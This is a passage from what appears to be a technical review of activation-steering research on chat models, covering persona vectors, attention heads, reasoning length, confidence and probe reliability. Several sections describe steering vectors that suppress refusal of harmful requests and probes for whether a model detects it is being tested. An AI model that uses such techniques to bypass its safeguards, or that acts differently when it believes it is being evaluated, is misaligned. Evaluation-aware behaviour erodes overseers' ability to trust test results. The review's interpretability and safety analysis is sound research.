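Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies mainly by making the models redirect their answers to something harmless, though some models also refused slightly more often. The axis therefore differs from the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured a cosine between the two directions of −0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B.

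Zhong and Li argue that refusal is more closely linked to another persona, the "compliant" one. When they added a vector for this persona while the models responded to 313 harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Yet the vector's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen (exact opposites would have a cosine of −1). They conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal, but that the persona blocks it in the later layers, before it reaches the output.

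Their main evidence comes from removing the persona direction again by directional ablation.

| Condition | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, direction removed at an earlier layer | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, direction removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, direction removed at a later layer | 85.9% | 75.7% |
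| Added, direction removed later still | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, random direction removed at a later layer | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The strongest restoration, to 96.8%, is the least informative. Adding a vector αv̂ and then removing everything along v̂ at the same layer gives

(h + αv̂) − ((h + αv̂)·v̂)v̂ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

The added vector cancels completely, so this row shows an unsteered model without its own persona component. It is a useful control, and it counts slightly against the claim. If ordinary compliance held refusals back, removing it should have raised Qwen's refusal rate above the usual 69.0%, but the rate was 67.1%. The row for an earlier layer doesn't help locate a gate, because the vector had not yet entered the stream.

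Removal at a later layer is better evidence. The layers in between had already processed the vector, yet Llama still refused 85.9% of the requests. Most of the effect must therefore depend on later layers using the vector. Removal at the last layer tested restored only about half of the refusals, presumably because more layers had already responded to the vector. The random control is weak because a random direction in thousands of dimensions contains almost none of the added vector, so removing it changes almost nothing.

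These results locate the effect in the later layers, but they don't show that it is a gate. A vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 can also cancel the refusal signal directly if it is long enough. At a length of 20, it moves the activation 3.6 units against the refusal direction. In the earlier example, a harmful request had 5 units along that direction, and the model refused above 3. The vector would reduce the 5 units to 1.4, so the model would answer.

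The persona vector could still be a refusal vector with its sign reversed, despite the low cosine. Some of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions also had low cosines with the general safety direction, yet they made Gemma refuse nearly everything. The prompts used to build the persona vector make this explanation more likely. The contrasting half instructed the model to evade or refuse questions, so subtracting their average activation makes the vector push against refusal.

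Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction back. This partly worked at later layers, raising Llama's refusals to 42.8% or 65.5%. At an earlier layer it appeared to make matters worse, with 95.8% of replies counted as getting past the model's safeguards. A separate safety classifier had flagged those replies as unsafe, but they scored 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information, below the unsteered model's 0.05. They are therefore poor evidence that the model had computed a refusal and then complied anyway.

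The fall in refusals could also be due to overdose, where the vector is so strong that it disrupts the model generally. Zhong and Li classed 56.2% of Llama's steered replies as degenerate, which would fit this explanation. But they applied that label to any reply that neither contained a refusal phrase nor counted as harmful, including 25.9% of Qwen's unsteered replies. Every steered reply to 50 harmless prompts was coherent, which makes a general breakdown less likely, although the prompts were simple questions. The study did not test a random vector of the same length, which would have checked for overdose more directly.

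Comparing refusal rates across levels of harmfulness could distinguish a gate from a push, which a single rate over all 313 requests can't do. A closed gate would make the model treat mildly and severely harmful requests alike, whereas a constant push would leave it more likely to refuse the severe ones.

Other persona vectors affect refusal less directly. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found that vectors for the user's perceived character changed how charitably a model interpreted a request, and so whether it refused. This looks like a change in representational content, because the model's representation of the situation changes before it answers or refuses.

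Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied vectors that have no obvious connection with refusal. They fine-tuned three models on replies that showed hallucination, with and without preventative steering against that trait. At the highest steering strength, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. The vector had less effect on hallucination itself, as scores that had started between 89% and 100% were still 95% and 70% respectively.

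Much of this effect is probably protection from the fine-tuning itself. After fine-tuning without steering, harmful requests succeeded on Llama 61% of the time with the hallucination data but only 8% with the sycophancy data. Examples of hallucination teach a model to answer questions it should decline, and that habit may carry over to harmful requests. If the vector already supplies a general push to answer during training, fine-tuning changes the weights less in that direction. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and each of their results comes from a single run. For sycophancy, the effects on refusal were smaller, and their direction differed between benchmarks.

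### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues looked for where a persona signal enters the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the persona vector changed direction sharply after one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. To find the heads responsible, they computed each head's persona vector and took its dot product with the vector for the whole attention layer. For example, if three heads have vectors (3, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the layer's vector is their sum, (2, 2), and the heads score 8, 2 and −2, which means the first head supplies most of the signal and the third reduces it.

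In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas studied, which included humour, sycophancy and helplessness. The researchers called these three "style modulation heads". In Qwen, they silenced these heads and then high-scoring heads in two other layers while the model followed a persona instruction. The persona weakened sharply, but the replies stayed coherent and general knowledge was unaffected. Silencing random heads did not have this effect.

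Steering only the style modulation heads usually preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. The researchers measured the highest average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or above. The table shows one typical case and one exception.

| Where the vector was added | Humour, Qwen | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
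| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the whole attention layer | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Style modulation heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Style modulation heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 25.9 |

The style modulation heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama, across eliciting and suppressing the six personas. Llama's three exceptions all involved strengthening a harmful trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour involves more than style and depends on circuits outside these heads. In two larger models, they found similar heads spread over several layers, so three heads are unlikely to be enough in general.

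They attribute the advantage of steering only a few heads to noise in the residual stream vector. A difference in means taken from the residual stream includes everything that happens to differ between the two sets of replies, and steering amplifies all of it. This is plausible, but the vector for a few heads is also confined to the directions those heads can write to, which may be enough to protect the rest of the stream even if the vector is noisy.

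Standard benchmarks did not detect the damage from ordinary steering. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the generated text was incoherent. Tang and colleagues also saw almost no change in MMLU scores while refusal changed greatly. The benchmark results for capping are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that capping leaves the text unharmed, although Lu and colleagues used a broader set of tests.

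The same few style modulation heads serve very different personas, which fits a regulatory interpretation. But attention heads copy information from other positions, and in these experiments the instructions at the start described the persona, so the heads may just be carrying that description to the reply. Moving the persona instruction to another part of the prompt and tracking where the heads attend would test this.

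### A switch and a character

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for separating the regulatory part of a persona from its content. They used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B when it replied as itself, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story.

Two early-layer features behaved much like a switch between detached and immersed writing. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature was active.

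| Setting | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Janitor | 100% | 100% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a story already begun | 20.5% | 100% |

Steering the two features upward made characters more vivid, while steering them downward made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part. Both features activate for a janitor and for a dog, so neither identifies the character. The first mostly marks the start of role-play or a requested story. The second stays active through stretches of a character's speech, which makes it the better candidate for a regulatory signal.

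Other features were specific to the character. Some introduced topics such as teaching or heavy machinery, and others made the tone childlike or gritty, for example. These features were rare in the early layer and much more common later. The four characters also kept many of the Assistant's features. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every character, but such features were almost absent when the model wrote stories. A role-played character therefore seems to combine the Assistant's habits, a mode that is largely the same across characters, and content specific to the role.

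The division is probably less tidy than this, because the researchers kept only features that differed between settings and used a language model to interpret the effects of steering them. They found a broadly similar organisation in Llama-3.1-8B. The immersed mode also sometimes appeared without a request for role-play, most often when users expressed stress or anger. Gemma entered it at once, while Llama drifted into it over several turns. This drift may be part of what Lu and colleagues measured in their therapy-like conversations.

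Lu and colleagues' data show that a model's distance from the Assistant along the axis and the character it adopts both matter for safety. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved Qwen about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies to the questions that followed. Across all roles, distance from the Assistant had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies. Capping can apparently limit this distance without erasing the character. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or steered them towards legal alternatives.

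## Signals for reasoning effort, confidence and being tested

A model reasons for longer on some problems than on others, answers some questions and abstains on others, and may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. These behaviours aren't tied to any topic or character. The signals behind them look more like settings of a process than refusal or persona directions do, so they are good candidates for regulatory signals.

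### A direction for reasoning length

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and usually write more for harder problems. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this length can be predicted before the reasoning starts. They recorded the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning and used linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens that followed. Predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 on held-out problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. The five main models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

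The researchers then subtracted the average activation on the easiest problems from the average at each harder level. The four resulting vectors had cosines of about 0.99 with one another and were longer for harder problems, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning. As with the refusal directions, subtracting a shared average would by itself give cosines nearer 0.5, so the activations do seem to move along a single line as problems get harder.

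Sheng and colleagues tested whether the direction affects reasoning by adding a multiple λ of the average vector at every layer and position. The table gives reasoning token counts and accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on a test of predicting a program's output.

| Model and test | λ = −0.2 | Unsteered | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | 1,022 (6%) | 6,998 (34%) | 8,380 (40%) |
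| 14B, science | 886 (15%) | 6,366 (51%) | 5,137 (50%) |
| QwQ-32B, science | 6,490 (48%) | 8,088 (61%) | 9,863 (56%) |
| 1.5B, program output | 1,972 (26%) | 4,682 (9%) | 10,482 (1%) |
| QwQ-32B, program output | 1,054 (94%) | 1,682 (99%) | 2,927 (98%) |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning in every row, and adding it usually lengthened it. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Adding a moderate amount of the vector raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest single gain, on a 30-problem competition, was from 61.3% to 67.1%, or 14 more correct answers in 240 attempts. The smallest model got worse at predicting program output as it reasoned longer, because it stopped following the instructions or ran out of space.

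Some of the shortening probably reflects damage to the model's output. The 7B model scored 6% on the science questions, far below the 25% that guessing would give, so many of its replies must have contained no usable answer. The study had no control with random vectors of the same length.

### A constant push on the decision to stop

Sheng and colleagues found that adding the vector lowers the logit of the token that ends the reasoning, which makes that token less likely, and that subtracting the vector does the opposite. This suggests a simple account in which the vector is a bias on stopping.

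Suppose a model stops with probability 1/1,000 at each token on an easy problem and 1/8,000 on a hard one, so that it reasons for 1,000 and 8,000 tokens on average. Lowering the log-odds of stopping by 0.5 on both problems raises those averages to about 1,650 and 13,200. Both grow by the same factor because the same change was applied to each problem. But the gap between them grows from 7,000 tokens to 11,550, which could be mistaken for greater sensitivity to difficulty. The gain test should therefore measure reasoning length on a logarithmic scale, just as it should measure refusal rates in log-odds.

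The results for program output fit a constant push well. Each increase of 0.05 in λ multiplied the 1.5B model's reasoning by a factor between 1.19 and 1.30, over a range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. For QwQ-32B, the factor was between 1.09 and 1.17. The fit is worse across tests. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 multiplied QwQ-32B's reasoning by 1.74 on program output but by only 1.22 on the science questions. The limit of 16,384 tokens per reply may explain the difference, since it cuts off the longest reasoning.

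The 14B model is harder to explain. Its reasoning on program output lengthened steadily with steering strength, but its reasoning on the science questions was longest without steering and got shorter when the model was steered in either direction. A constant bias can't produce that reversal. It is the closest result here to noradrenaline's inverted U, but it could also be an effect of steering too strongly.

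Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the stopping token results from the model's plan rather than causing it. When they multiplied that token's logit directly, the models behaved erratically. Multiplying it by 0.8 left most of them reasoning until they ran out of space, with accuracy near zero. But this can be a large change. If the logit is 30, it subtracts 6, which makes the token about 400 times less likely relative to any other. Subtracting a small constant would test the idea fairly.

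*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers along directions associated with the end of reasoning. Output length changed roughly steadily with steering strength up to 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about 1% at strengths up to 0.4. Above 0.8, the added text became increasingly repetitive, so more tokens no longer meant more reasoning.

### Difficulty or planned length?

Sheng and colleagues built their vector from easy and hard problems, so it may represent a problem's difficulty, which is information about the input. It may instead represent how long the model will reason. Models usually reason longer on harder problems, so accurate predictions of length don't show which of the two the vector represents.

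Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) report a contrasting result in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They trained a linear probe to predict the difficulty of programming problems from activations in the same 7B model, then steered along the probe's direction while the model reasoned. For comparison, they also steered along a random direction and one perpendicular to the probe's. The model wrote between 38,000 and 41,000 tokens on average at every steering strength in every direction.

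These results are compatible because the two studies used different directions. Gjølbye and colleagues statistically removed reasoning length from both the activations and the difficulty scores before training their probe, and a direction stripped of information about length is unlikely to control length. They also steered at a single layer, whereas Sheng and colleagues steered at all of them. The results suggest that difficulty alone doesn't determine how long the model reasons, and that Sheng and colleagues' vector works because of the information it carries about length. That favours the regulatory reading, though steering with a vector like theirs at one layer, with a random control, would be a much better test.

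### Six states and "artificial neuromodulation"

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, claim most explicitly that steering works like neuromodulation. They propose that models maintain several "functional metacognitive states", internal variables about the model's own situation that affect how it reasons. To find these states, they prepend two different framings to the same question.

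| State | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Someone will score the answer | A friend is asking casually |
| Self-assessed capability | The model is an expert mathematician | The model is small and often wrong |
| Perceived risk | Errors will have serious consequences | The problem is only practice |
| Computational effort | Answer at once, without explanation | Take time and show the reasoning |
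| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a five-year-old |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise fact | Explore the topic creatively |

For each state, they made 200 pairs of prompts and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two framings apart using the activation at the last prompt token. Average accuracy at the best layers rose from 63% in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B parameters) to 85% in the 14B model and almost 100% in the 30B and 235B models. It was 74% in Llama-4-Scout. The six probe directions were nearly perpendicular; the largest absolute cosine between any two was 0.25.

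Li and colleagues then scaled each direction to length one and added it, with a positive or negative sign, while the models solved school mathematics problems. They scored each reply on features such as hedging, technical terms and brevity. The table shows the score with the positive sign minus the score with the negative sign.

| State | 0.6B | 14B | 30B | 235B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
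| Evaluation awareness | 0.06 | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Self-assessed capability | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.14 | −0.44 | 0.07 |
| Perceived risk | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Computational effort | 0.27 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 1.13 | −0.63 |
| Audience expertise | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Intentionality | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.31 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues report that steering the 30B model towards the "answer at once" end of the effort direction cut replies by 28%, from 686 to 491 words, and raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. In the 14B model, steering along the capability direction raised accuracy from 25% to 44%. Audience expertise had almost no effect in four of the models, even though probes could read it almost perfectly in one of them. They describe it as a state the model encodes but does not use.

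They conclude that steering is "a form of artificial neuromodulation", which changes the gain of internal control variables without rewriting what the model knows.

### What the probes and the accuracy figures measure

The probes may only be detecting the wording of the prompts. Every positive prompt for audience expertise mentions a PhD researcher and every negative one a five-year-old, so a probe could succeed by detecting those words. In the 30B model, the effort probe was already perfect after the first layer, where the model has done little beyond copying information between words. Li and colleagues tested the probes on questions from a different benchmark and found an average accuracy of 81% in the Qwen models. But they used the same framings, so the test shows that the probes don't depend on the question but doesn't show whether they would work with new wording.

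The small sample sizes are also a problem. All the probe accuracies for the 235B model and Llama-4-Scout are multiples of one seventh, which suggests about seven test prompts. Random guessing would get at least five of seven right 23% of the time, and the reported figure is the best of many layers, so Llama's scores of 71% are weak evidence. The 235B model's probes were perfect at most layers for most states, which is harder to explain by chance.

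The small cosines don't establish six independent states either, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and the probes for different states come from different layers. When Li and colleagues analysed the raw differences in average activation instead, a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variation across the six states. They interpret it as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt, which would mean that much of the raw contrast isn't specific to any one state. But both prompts in each pair contain an added framing, so a signal for modification should largely cancel in the difference. The component might instead reflect one or two states whose differences are much larger than the others.

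Both accuracy gains are small and come from 16 questions. The rise from 81% to 88% is one extra correct answer. In the capability result, 25% is the accuracy when the researchers steered towards low capability. The 14B model scored 38% without steering, so steering in the positive direction also added one correct answer.

Even 38% is suspiciously low for a 14B model on school mathematics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a 256-token limit gave misleading results in an earlier run of the 30B model, whose accuracy reached 81% to 94% once they allowed 4,096 tokens. The 14B model's replies averaged about 150 words in every condition, roughly what 256 tokens would allow, so its accuracy may mostly measure whether it reached an answer before the cutoff. With the longer limit, steering the 30B model towards high capability lowered its accuracy from 88% to 81%.

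The effort result is more plausible because the change in length is large. But the number of lines per reply was nearly the same for both signs (31.6 and 30.8), so a few very long replies may account for most of the drop. Steering the other way, towards thorough reasoning, left the length unchanged at 680 words.

Steering also reproduced little of the framings' effect. In the 30B model, changing the effort framing moved the score by 4.79, while steering moved it by 0.44. The signs in the table differ between models for every state except audience expertise, where the only sizeable effect is −0.50 in the largest model. That effect contradicts the description of the state as unused. Adding all six directions together raised the audience score in the same model by 0.85. The study had no random-direction control, and with 16 questions, random vectors might well produce effects of this size.

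The neuromodulation claim goes well beyond the results. Li and colleagues did not vary the evidence in the input, so they could not distinguish gain from bias, and they tried only one dose in each direction. Their premise that neuromodulators don't convey task information is also too strong, because dopamine can convey it.

### Is the model being tested?

Evaluation awareness has received more scrutiny than the other five states. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from people's requests to a chatbot. When Devbunova rewrote the chatbot requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

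The error fell to 7.2% after training on a mixture in which format no longer predicted the label. This suggests that activations contain more than format, but the new probe might have learned to recognise the datasets, because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and the "casual tests" were all opening lines from one collection of dialogues.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each pair. This gave 36 difference-in-means directions for each of ten models. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings averaged 0.37. Directions from different wordings therefore share something, but most of each direction depends on the phrasing.

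Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and measured awareness ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording, so the choice of wording could reverse a conclusion about model size. Noël also scrambled the labels behind one published set of directions, which removed their meaning, yet the scrambled versions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Li and colleagues used fixed framings for each state, so the same doubt applies to all six states.

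A direction of this kind can still affect behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built one from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. The direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance at the best layer of each of the six models. But it barely predicted which replies would mention being tested, with a rank correlation below 0.19. The correlation was low partly because such replies were rare. Even in the model that mentioned tests most often, only 6% of replies did so, which would limit a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.4.

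In the steered models, pushing towards the "evaluator" end raised talk of being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The vector came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so like the wedding vector, it may simply represent a topic, and the result doesn't show that the models had entered a testing mode. Better evidence of such a mode would be a change in some other behaviour, such as caution or honesty, in replies that never mention a test.

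### Confidence

Evidence that models use an internal signal is stronger for confidence. Entropy neurons show that a model can adjust how sharply it favours its most likely tokens. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a more deliberate use of confidence in Gemma 3 27B, which could either answer a question or abstain. The model was steered with a vector made by contrasting high-confidence and low-confidence cases. It abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

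The effect is large and orderly, but it could be a bias, because a constant push against abstention would produce the same fall in abstention. The study defined confidence as the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining, so the vector may partly be a direction for not abstaining. Applying the gain test, by plotting abstention against the unsteered model's accuracy on each question, could settle this.

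*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered six models along a direction that predicts whether an answer is correct. It compared this with steering along random and perpendicular directions on 617 questions, a control that Li and colleagues lack. In Qwen2-7B, the learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of the dose, and neither control had a significant effect. The learned direction's advantage over the controls was at least 4 points in every model. These effects are modest, but they depend on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

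### Why a readable signal may not be one the model uses

A probe finds a direction along which two groups of activations differ reliably. Steering along that direction works only if later layers respond to it, and a reliable difference doesn't guarantee that they do.

Suppose an activation has two channels. The mean of channel A differs by 1 between true and false statements, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean of channel B differs by 4, with a standard deviation of 4. If the noise in the two channels is independent, the best linear probe divides each difference by the channel's variance, which gives weights of (100, 0.25). This probe uses almost only channel A and makes hardly any mistakes. The difference in means is (1, 4), which points mostly along B and classifies only about 70% of statements correctly.

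Suppose later layers read only B. A step of length one along the probe direction changes B by 0.0025, compared with 0.97 for a step of the same length along the difference in means, so the better probe is almost useless for steering.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports this pattern in real models. It compared directions ranging from a probe to the difference in means, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For truthfulness, directions near the probe end barely steered. In Gemma, the difference in means steered well but classified poorly. For sentiment, directions in between steered most strongly, and in Qwen their effect reached 1.6 times that of the difference in means.

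*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) shows that the gap can be narrowed by first finding the directions with the largest effects on later layers, then training probes only within those directions. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while median probe accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently relied on directions with little effect on later layers.

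A model may also leave a readable signal unused because the same information is available elsewhere. If attention heads can read "PhD researcher" directly from the prompt, later layers don't need a summary of the audience at the last token. That could explain why steering audience expertise had so little effect, although a dose of length one may also have been too small.

The model's own reports show a similar gap. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences labelled according to the model's own activation along a chosen direction, then asked it to label new ones. It learned to do this, especially for a direction related to morality and for directions along which activations vary a lot. But it did significantly worse than an ideal observer with access to the activations. This means that much of what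 a probe could read was not available for the model to report.

Even a direction that steers on average may not predict the effect of steering in individual cases. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it, so the probe's confidence couldn't identify the cases where steering would help. About 88% of the contrast behind the steering vector overlapped with activity the model needed for the task, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

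## Why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A vector that steers well on average can still shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on many individual inputs. How often this should happen, and on which inputs, depends on whether the vector acts as a bias, a change in gain or a piece of content.

### What each reading predicts

Let x be the log-odds of the desired behaviour on some input before steering. Adding a weak steering vector s with coefficient α changes x by approximately αJs, where J is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activation. J can differ between inputs because later layers respond differently to different prompts. The vector is a pure bias if Js is the same for every input, and it raises the gain if Js is proportional to x. If the vector carries content, Js should be large where that content is relevant and close to zero elsewhere.

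The table gives the probability of the behaviour on three inputs. The content in the last row is relevant only to input A.

| Effect of steering | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Bias: adds 1 to the log-odds | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| Gain: multiplies the log-odds by 1.5 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Content: adds 3 on input A only | 50% | 50% | 95% |

As in the refusal example, a bias shifts every input by the same amount in log-odds, but it shifts the borderline input most in percentage points. Higher gain makes the behaviour rarer on input A because the behaviour was already less likely than not. The content vector works on any input where its content matters, regardless of how likely the behaviour was before steering.

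Normalisation complicates the prediction for a bias because a long vector also scales down the evidence. If the scaling factor is k, the log-odds go from x to k(x + b), a change of kb − (1 − k)x. With b = 1 and k = 0.8, the log-odds rise by 1.4 for input A but only 0.2 for input C. Above x = 4, where the behaviour was already 98% likely, the vector makes it slightly less likely.

### A third of inputs move the wrong way

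Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, with each set about one attitude or behaviour, such as accepting changes to one's goals. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means vector in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured the log-odds between the two answers, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other.

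Steering moved the average log-odds in the intended direction, but it moved the log-odds the other way on about a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3% in the most reliable set to 50% in the least reliable.

A constant bias would shift every input in the same direction. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a third of them can be negative only if their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their mean, so the effect varies more between inputs than the average shift would suggest. In the most reliable set, the standard deviation would be about half the mean, so "bias" is a fair description.

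*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer version of the work, gives effect sizes for seven ways of writing the training prompts. Across these, the average shift in the six most steerable sets ranged from 2.12 to 3.15, and the effect reversed on 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs. A shift of 2.12 would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 89%. In the six least steerable sets, the effect reversed on around half the inputs, and the average shift was negative with some prompts.

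The seven kinds of prompt produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sets that were easy to steer with one vector were mostly easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. The correlations across individual inputs were much lower, and some were negative. An input that one vector steers in the opposite direction may therefore respond as intended to another vector for the same behaviour.

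### Agreement among the training differences

A steering vector is the average of activation differences, one from each training question. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for question sets whose individual differences pointed in directions closer to that of the average. Steering also worked better for sets where the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering vector.

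Even in the most steerable sets, the individual differences align only modestly with the steering vector. The steering vector is their average, and averaging vectors that point in different directions cancels part of them, so it is shorter than a typical difference. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and over four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a set have the same length, their mean cosine with the steering vector is one divided by this ratio. The mean cosine is then about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable, which correspond to typical angles of about 60 degrees and more than 75 degrees.

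More training data would not help much. With 150 questions, most vectors already had a cosine above 0.95 with a vector computed from 500.

The answer words may cause much of the disagreement. The researchers usually read the activations at the answer token, so each difference contains a behaviour part and a word part, which is "Yes" minus "No" or the reverse, depending on the question. If the two parts are perpendicular and the word parts cancel in the average, the steering vector is the behaviour part alone. A typical difference is then twice as long as the steering vector if the word part is 1.7 times as long as the behaviour part, and four times as long if it is 3.9 times as long.

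The cancellation is also unlikely to be exact. If "Yes" shows the behaviour in 135 questions and "No" in 115, then 8% of the word part remains in the vector. Later layers may convert this remainder directly into an answer. A push towards "Yes" works against the behaviour wherever "No" shows it, so a strong enough push would reverse the steering effect on about half the inputs, as in the worst sets. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) notes that Tan and colleagues had traced a substantial part of the variation between inputs to spurious biases, which fits this explanation.

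*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem at large doses, where a vector can act as an "answer-token button" that pushes the model toward one answer letter, whichever option that letter stands for. If an experimenter balances the assignment of letters to options, the push cancels out in the average and the vector appears to have no effect.

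Training differences can agree closely and still produce a vector that steers poorly. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, but the vectors steered no better. A shared instruction adds a similar component to every difference, and that component may represent the instruction rather than anything that produces the behaviour.

Braun also trained linear classifiers to separate activations with and without the behaviour. The classifiers succeeded almost perfectly, even in sets that steered poorly. This is weak evidence that these behaviours have a clean direction that averaging misses, because each classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size.

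### Steering as a shift in prior belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives the most precise version of the bias account. It describes a model's behaviour as depending on a belief about whether some concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the concept after reading a prompt are the prior log-odds plus the evidence in the prompt. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt add evidence, and steering changes the prior.

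This follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds of a concept are a linear readout w·h + c of the activation h, then adding md to h changes them by m(w·d). That amount doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for every prompt. With N examples in the prompt and steering strength m, the full model is

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−ρ), and p = σ(log-odds)

Here b is the prior without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the strength of the evidence. When ρ is positive, the exponent is less than one, so each new example adds less than the one before.

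The table uses a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 to show how the two influences combine.

| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

One unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every column. With no examples, the first unit raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points, but with 16 examples it raises it by 38. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly even though the underlying belief changes smoothly. The model gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

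N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−ρ))

In the example, this is 36 without steering, 16 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2.

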